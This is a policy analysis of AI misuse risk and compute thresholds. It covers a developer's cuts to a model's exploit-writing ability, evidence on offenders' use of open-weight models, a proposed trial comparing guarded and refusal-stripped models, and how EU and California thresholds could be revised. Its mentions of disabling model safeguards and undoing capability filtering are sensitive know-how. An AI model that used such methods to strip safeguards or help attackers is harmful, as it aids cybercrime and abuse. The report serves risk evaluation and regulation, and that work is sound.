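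Moonshot tested Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without the cuts to its hacking skills on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, giving each model three attempts to run its own code on the target. The version without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released version on 81.0%. The previous model, K3, scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

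The cuts reduced the improvement over K3 from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth. Their effect looks larger when measured by the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. That might slow down an attacker who needs one particular exploit. If attempts were independent, one or two more would make up the difference, but they probably aren't fully independent, since the released model may be unable to exploit some flaws however often it tries.

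OpenAI had less success with milder filtering. It roughly halved the biology-related material in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without the reduction. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a range of studies that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. The paper leaves open whether filtering can limit hacking, where the dangerous skills are closely tied to useful ones. Moonshot's result suggests that it can, but only a little, probably because a model that is very good at ordinary programming has already learned most of what it needs for hacking.

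The 81% is also a lower limit on what an attacker could get from the model, because Moonshot reported only the released version's performance, and training on the missing material could raise it. A test like OpenAI's, in which the developer tries to undo the cuts, would show how long the protection is likely to last.

Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express. The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But the model's marginal risk depends mainly on what attackers could already use freely. Moonshot's best defense may be that attackers already had alternatives, since DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on the same test by Moonshot's own figures, higher than the released K3.1 Pro.

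### Which models offenders use

US government evaluations of Chinese models show what those models would do for an attacker, but not how often attackers use them. Much less is recorded about actual misuse, and the records include both weaker models without safeguards and stronger models with them.

Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case of open-weight models helping offenders more than stronger models with safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it with AI. Offenders evidently prefer a model without restrictions to a better one that refuses. The argument that access matters more than capability fits image generation unusually well, because the offender doesn't need the model to carry out a long chain of difficult steps.

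The evidence is less clear for text models. Casper and colleagues cite research that identified open-weight models adapted for malicious tasks, and note that people have altered thousands of others to disable their safeguards. The number of altered models doesn't show how much criminal use there is, since many people dislike refusals for lawful reasons. Wallace and colleagues cite OpenAI's reports of hackers and other malicious users who used closed language models for phishing messages and exploits, so safeguards don't drive every malicious user away from closed models.

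Counting published cases would give a misleading answer, because companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can watch what people do on their own services, while nobody can watch everybody who runs a downloaded model. Suppose 100 offenders use closed models and 300 use unchecked ones. The companies catch 40 of the first group, and investigators happen to trace 6 of the second:

| | Closed models | Unchecked models |
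|---|---|---|
| **Offenders** | 100 (25%) | 300 (75%) |
| **Published cases** | 40 (87%) | 6 (13%) |

Three quarters of the offenders used something other than a closed model, but the published cases alone make closed models look like the main problem. A company that is better at catching misuse makes its own model look worse. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and an offender who was caught early may have received very little help from the model.

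The bias is weaker for images. An illegal image is evidence in itself, and investigators can find it without access to anyone's account. A phishing email or malicious code usually doesn't show whether a model wrote it, or which one. This difference may partly explain why open-weight models are so prominent in abuse imagery and so much less visible in hacking.

### What would settle the question

Most studies measure only half of the formula. Capability tests switch the safeguards off, and safeguard tests count refusals without checking how far the attacker got. A better trial would randomly assign people of similar skill to one of five groups and give them all the same task:

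1. The internet alone.
2. The strongest closed model with its normal safeguards, including account bans.
3. The strongest closed model with its safeguards off.
4. The best open-weight model with its refusals removed.
5. Both the guarded closed model and the altered open-weight model.

Comparing the second group with the fourth would answer the question directly. Comparing the second with the third would show how much help the safeguards prevent, and the fifth group would show whether combining models matters as much as in the invented example. The task would have to be a harmless stand-in that the developer sets its filters to treat as forbidden. The trial would need about 290 people in each group, or nearly 1,500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 30%.

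It would also need separate results for different kinds of attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that testers specify in advance the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organization, infrastructure, money and time. A trial of novices with one afternoon each could find that neither model helps much, while a well-funded team with six months might benefit from both.

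Better crime data would help as well. Police could record which AI models they find on the devices and accounts of convicted hackers and fraudsters. These records would miss the most careful offenders, who avoid arrest, but they wouldn't depend on which companies monitor their users. Casper and colleagues also call for better ways to trace altered copies of open-weight models, which would make it easier to link a crime to a model.

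A useful first test for hacking would be inexpensive because it needs no human participants. In its safeguard test, CAISI gave ten exploit-writing tasks to GLM-5.2 and several US models with their safeguards on, and counted how many messages each model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it. Scoring the exploits each model had produced by then would directly measure how much it helps an attacker.

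## What happens to a threshold as models improve

The models in these comparisons will soon be out of date, and so will any threshold based on them. As AI improves, a fixed compute threshold goes wrong in two ways. More models will exceed it as budgets grow and chips get cheaper, while better training methods will let developers build very capable models that stay below it.

### More models cross a fixed line

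In April 2025 about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26, according to estimates that Kumar and Manning cite. They expect both numbers to rise steeply by the end of 2028:

| Line | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10^25 FLOP** | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| **10^26 FLOP** | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
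| **One tenth of the largest training run so far** | Not counted | 14 to 16 new models a year | 6 to 35 a year |

Each year also brings more new models above the fixed lines than the year before, while the number near the leader stays almost flat. The reason lies in how Kumar and Manning make the forecast. They first project the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They then divide the part used for training among models of different sizes, in roughly the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of all training compute. If that continues, a simplified version of their calculation is:

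models near the leader = 0.9 ÷ (largest run's share of all training compute × average size relative to the largest run)

Suppose a group of models accounts for 90% of all training compute, the largest run uses 15%, and the average model in the group is 40% as large as the largest. The group then contains 0.9 ÷ (0.15 × 0.4) = 15 models. This number depends only on relative compute, so it would still be 15 if every developer's budget quadrupled. But any developer whose largest run had used more than a quarter of a fixed compute threshold could then cross it.

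The result depends heavily on the largest run's share. When Kumar and Manning checked their method against past years, they varied the share from 5% to 50%. In the simplified formula, the number of models near the leader falls from 45 at a 5% share to four or five at 50%.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes similar projections for 10^26 FLOP. Its three scenarios differ mainly in how much developers invest and how many of them keep up with the leader:

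| Scenario | Largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models near the largest run in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conservative** | $30 billion | 3 | About 10 | 61 |
| **Median** | $200 billion | 11 | About 30 | 235 |
| **Aggressive** | $1 trillion | Over 50 | About 80 | 528 |

If the median grows at a steady rate between the two dates, it reaches about 120 models at the end of 2028. That is higher than Kumar and Manning's median of 81 but within their range.

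Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. It also counts a base model and its later versions as one model, such as DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A law that treated each substantially modified version as a new model would cover more models than the forecasts count. But Kumar and Manning point out that the EU wouldn't regulate a model that is only available in China.

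The Center for Data Innovation notes that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 FLOP when President Biden's executive order introduced that threshold in 2023. Even in the conservative scenario, dozens of models exceed it by 2030. A state office that only receives short reports could probably handle that many, but it would need a much larger staff to test or audit each model.

### Capable models stay under it

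The forecasts assume that leading developers keep training much larger models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. Many used far less, according to IT之家. Kaplan also said that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, which casts doubt on any count that uses such estimates to decide which models exceed a threshold.

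*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, clarified on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so leaving out the later stages of training doesn't explain why it is low. California's SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so these models fall outside its definition of a frontier model.

The law may still cover Anthropic as a company. Anthropic easily passes the revenue test for the heavier duties, so its obligations depend on whether it has started training any model meant to exceed 10^26 operations:

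| Duty under SB 53 | If Anthropic has started a model meant to exceed 10^26 | If it hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk** | Yes | No |
| **Send the state summaries of risks from internal use** | Yes, for models above the line | No |
| **Publish a report on releasing a Claude model below the line** | No | No |

The first column is more likely to be right. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and guesses that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 used more than 10^26. But if Anthropic has no model above 10^26, SB 53 doesn't apply to one of the world's leading AI developers. Plans for a larger model wouldn't change that until training began, and Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next flagship from November to January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

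In either case, the law lets Anthropic release a frontier-level model without publishing a report on it. The public loses little in practice, because Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but a more secretive developer with equally good methods could publish nothing under the same law. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and may still cover many of these models, though Kaplan didn't disclose how far below 10^26 they were.

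Anthropic had expected its compute to grow faster. In March 2025 it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, released that year, used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, by Epoch AI's estimate, whereas earlier generations had each used roughly a hundred times more than the last. Another hundredfold increase would have taken about 10^27 FLOP.

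Training runs stopped growing partly because chips were scarce. A 10^27 FLOP run would have needed at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025, and the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Researchers had also found ways to improve performance that took less compute. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to return to larger training runs, so the pause may have been temporary.

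Better methods therefore worsen the problem of capable models falling below the threshold, but ease the problem of too many models exceeding it. A developer that uses these methods to save money stays under the threshold with a more capable model, so the number of models above it grows more slowly than forecast. A developer that instead spends the savings on a larger training run crosses the threshold. The 2025 forecasts of how many models would exceed the threshold now look somewhat high because it misses more of the models it was meant to catch.

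backslashN sees a wider problem for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. One such proposal would let researchers publish better training methods, on the assumption that every cluster big enough to exploit them would be under supervision. If frontier models need less than 10^26 operations, smaller clusters that nobody monitors may soon be big enough, if they aren't already.

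### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a given level of capability needs. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that it improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take:

- 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year
- 10^26 ÷ 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP after two years
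- 10^26 ÷ 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP after three years

The compute needed to train a model with the same ability would fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, training such a model would cost roughly $325,000 after three years, even if compute got no cheaper.

This is a rough extrapolation, and other estimates are much lower. The Reason Foundation says efficiency often doubles every 16 months. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the public training methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year.

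| Estimate | Gain per year | Compute needed after three years for what takes 10^26 now | Time until it needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reason Foundation** | 1.7-fold | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.4 years |
| **Patel and Han** | 1.9-fold | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 years |
| **Ho and colleagues** | 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.3 years |

A regulator could leave a threshold unchanged for a couple of years if it relied on the first two rows, but would need to revise it almost immediately if it relied on the third.

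Part of the difference comes from what the studies measure. Patel and Han looked only at pre-training, so they left out reasoning training, which greatly improved models with little extra compute. They also used at most 10^19 operations per model, ten million times less than California's threshold, and scored the models on fairly easy questions. Epoch AI describes a broader method that combines the trend in capability scores with data on how much compute different models used, then separates the improvement due to larger training runs from that due to better software. This captures more of what developers do, but depends on compute figures that many companies keep secret. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent models, as Kaplan says they have for Claude, the gain in efficiency could be larger than the calculation suggests.

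Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's made-up example, a mixture-of-experts design makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. The sixfold estimate comes mostly from large models, so some of those gains would shrink for somebody trying to reproduce today's leading model at the much smaller scale of 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

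If the first model to reach a given level of ability used compute wastefully, its successors will also look much more efficient than they would otherwise, even if the best methods have barely changed. And because distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, some of the apparent improvement in training comes from reusing the compute that went into the large model.

The pace may also be changing. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the acceleration came from AI's help with the research (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR measured capability rather than efficiency, but faster research will probably improve both. A regulator can't count on exactly sixfold a year, but can safely assume that a fixed amount of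 compute will produce considerably more dangerous ability in three years than it does now.

### Old abilities spread while the leaders move ahead

Cheaper training doesn't necessarily let small developers catch up with large ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. More people can afford to train a model with a given level of ability (the access effect), and every developer gets a better model for the same money, including those who already spend the most (the performance effect).

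An invented example shows both effects. A large developer uses 10^26 operations for each new model and a small one uses 10^24, and neither budget changes. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, their models are as good as models that would have taken this much compute at the start:

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 10^26 | 10^24 |
| **After one year** | 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^24 |
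| **After two years** | 3.6 × 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| **After three years** | 2.2 × 10^28 | 2.2 × 10^26 |

During the third year, the small developer passes the level where the large one started. If a model at that level can help with a serious cyberattack, the small developer now has such a model and may have no security team. But the large developer is still a hundred times ahead, and any new danger is likely to appear in its models first.

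The example assumes that both developers get the same methods at the same time, but leaders may keep a discovery secret for a while, which widens the gap. Followers can narrow it by copying what has already worked and skipping the failed experiments. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Drafting includes distillation, reading about promising techniques, buying the same training material for less, and stealing secrets. The article estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind US ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely.

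ChinaTalk argues that if US companies held back each new model for an extra six months of testing, Chinese developers would also wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, and the gap might stay about the same. If so, a threshold that covers only the leading developers can still slow the spread of dangerous abilities, provided that its rules delay release, which a duty to publish a report wouldn't do.

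Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that the leaders' head start is useful because it gives society some warning. If leading developers test for new dangers and share what they find, governments have time to prepare before many others can build similar models. This is a good argument for paying special attention to the frontier, but that attention has to lead to some preparation, because the same abilities will later reach developers whom the threshold doesn't cover.

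### Should the line rise or fall?

A regulator who wants to cover only the leaders has to raise a compute line over time. One who wants to cover every model above a certain level of danger has to lower it. Over three years, the two aims lead to wildly different numbers. The first row below uses Epoch AI's median assumption that the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year:

| Aim | Change to the line each year | A line of 10^26 after three years |
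|---|---|---|
| **Keep the same distance behind the largest run** | Multiply by 4.6 | 9.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| **Keep the rule simple** | None | 10^26 FLOP |
| **Cover the same ability, with slow efficiency gains** | Divide by 1.7 | About 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| **Cover the same ability, with fast efficiency gains** | Divide by 6 | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP |

Raising the threshold keeps the regulator's workload manageable, as does any threshold set relative to the leading models. Epoch AI concludes that a regulator must either cope with a large number of models or increase the threshold. But a higher threshold doesn't address abilities that were dangerous last year and that many more developers can now give their models. And if leading developers improve their models through better methods rather than more compute, the threshold could rise above the compute they use. A threshold of 9.7 × 10^27 FLOP would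 be almost a hundred times the compute of most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

Lowering the threshold would make it track the danger more closely, but it would soon cover too many developers to be practical. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, and lowering California's threshold to match three years of sixfold annual gains would bring it most of the way down to that level. A university group can cross a threshold that low for about $325,000, so it would no longer exempt small developers, which was one of the main reasons to use compute. Most of the models it covered would also be harmless.

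Keeping the threshold fixed lets developers plan. But the longer it stays the same, the more capable a model can be without crossing it, so an unamended law exempts increasingly dangerous models even as it covers more companies.

Better defenses complicate the case for lowering the threshold, because they can make the same ability less dangerous. Suppose a model can break into 30 of 100 hospital networks in 2026. By 2029 the hospitals have fixed the flaws it relied on, and the same model can break into only three. Models at the 2026 level now pose a tenth of the original danger, and restricting them all might keep useful tools from the hospitals' own security staff. A regulator could reasonably allow the release of models that it would have held back three years earlier.

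How quickly a threshold can be loosened depends on the kind of harm. Companies can repair software within weeks, and UA.News reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities as part of its recent security work. Vaccines and better hospital ventilation take much longer, so a threshold for help with biological weapons should loosen more slowly. A regulator could check its assumptions about defenses by keeping a copy of a model from the year it set the threshold and testing that model every year against up-to-date defenses. If the old model still succeeds as often, the regulator can't cite better defenses as a reason to relax the threshold.

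A single compute threshold cannot both select the leading models for early testing and disclosure and track a fixed level of danger. Raising the threshold makes sense for selecting the leading models. Tracking a fixed level of danger requires testing what models can do, because lowering the threshold every year would cover hundreds of harmless models and still miss some dangerous ones.

### Who gets to change the number

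Whatever the aim, somebody has to make the change, and the procedures differ most in what happens when nobody acts:

| Procedure | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| **EU delegated act** | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | 10^25 stays |
| **California's annual recommendations** | State legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology | 10^26 stays |
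| **Expiry date** | Legislature | The line disappears |
| **Agency discretion** | Regulator | The regulator's last decision stands, or there is no line |

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". It does this through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission can adopt under powers that an existing law gives it. The Act mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change, but doesn't clearly say whether the thresholds should go up or down. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower them if the aim is to cover the same abilities. More efficient hardware makes large runs affordable for more companies, which is a reason to raise the thresholds if the aim is to cover only a few.

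The Commission has been looking for better information for such decisions. In April 2026 it considered combining forecasts from across the industry on computing capacity, algorithmic efficiency and available data, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. Under a related proposal, each provider would estimate when its future models might exceed the highest level of risk that its existing ones have reached. These forecasts would help the Commission revise a threshold before it became outdated, though companies that want a higher threshold would have some reason to skew their estimates.

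California's procedure is slower, and the Reason Foundation doubts whether the Department of Technology can persuade the legislature to follow its recommendations. If a change took a year to pass and come into force, a threshold that was accurate when the department proposed it could be out of date by a factor of six by the time it applied.

The state may change its law in other ways first. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes recommendations that Newsom published in November 2026, from a process that included four outside experts. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training and after release, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. If the baseline standards applied to every developer, it would matter less which ones were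 above 10^26. But CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large AI systems would have extra duties, such as proving that they can shut a model down. The state would therefore still need to define "large". Legislators can introduce bills from December 7.

The recommendations would also require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could use that figure to anticipate faster efficiency gains, which it can't do with a total for each finished model.

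An expiry date would force the legislature to revisit the threshold. For example, a law could make the 10^26 figure lapse after two years unless legislators renew or replace it. But a divided legislature might do neither because of an unrelated dispute, and the most capable models would then lose all coverage. A safer law would automatically replace the expired figure with a formula, such as one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. The models would stay covered, and companies that disliked the formula would have a reason to help agree on a new number.

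Leaving the threshold to an agency's discretion is the fastest option. In an essay dated November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law for companies that build the most powerful models or ones close to them. UA.News notes that the essay doesn't specify the amount of compute or level of capability at which the law's duties would begin. Amodei wants the law to forbid companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels without matching safeguards, and to let the regulator set those levels.

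An agency with discretion over the threshold can respond to a new model or training method within weeks, and can correct its own mistakes. But a start-up or open-weight developer reading the law wouldn't know whether it applied to them, and the largest companies would have the most staff to influence the agency's decision. The secrecy around the US government's framework for frontier models shows how serious these problems can be. Discretion works better if the law states the threshold's purpose and the agency has to publish each change in advance, with its reasons.

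Annual review may be too slow under any of these procedures. When efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold meant to track a constant ability is 2.4 times too high after six months. If the same gain took only six months, the threshold would be six times too high by then.

### The EU's unfinished revision

The EU has been able to change its threshold since the AI Act came into force, and has been discussing a change since at least mid-2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that July that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold, together with a mechanism for companies to rebut it. The Commission planned to brief member states on September 18, and preferred to keep this separate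 from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

By April 2026 the Commission hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months and that the rules would become enforceable in August. That date has passed, and the threshold in the Act is still 10^25.

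Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP would match the US state laws and, in Kumar and Manning's median forecast, cut the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2028 from 165 to 81. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that these benefits don't justify the loss of coverage. Most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. To cover them, the Commission would have to designate them individually and justify each decision.

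If the Commission ruled on providers' rebuttals faster and more predictably, it could exempt ordinary models without automatically exempting the leading ones. This would also help the French and German companies that their governments want to protect, as long as those companies' models really are behind the frontier. If the Commission does raise the threshold, it should first decide how to identify highly capable models that fall below it.
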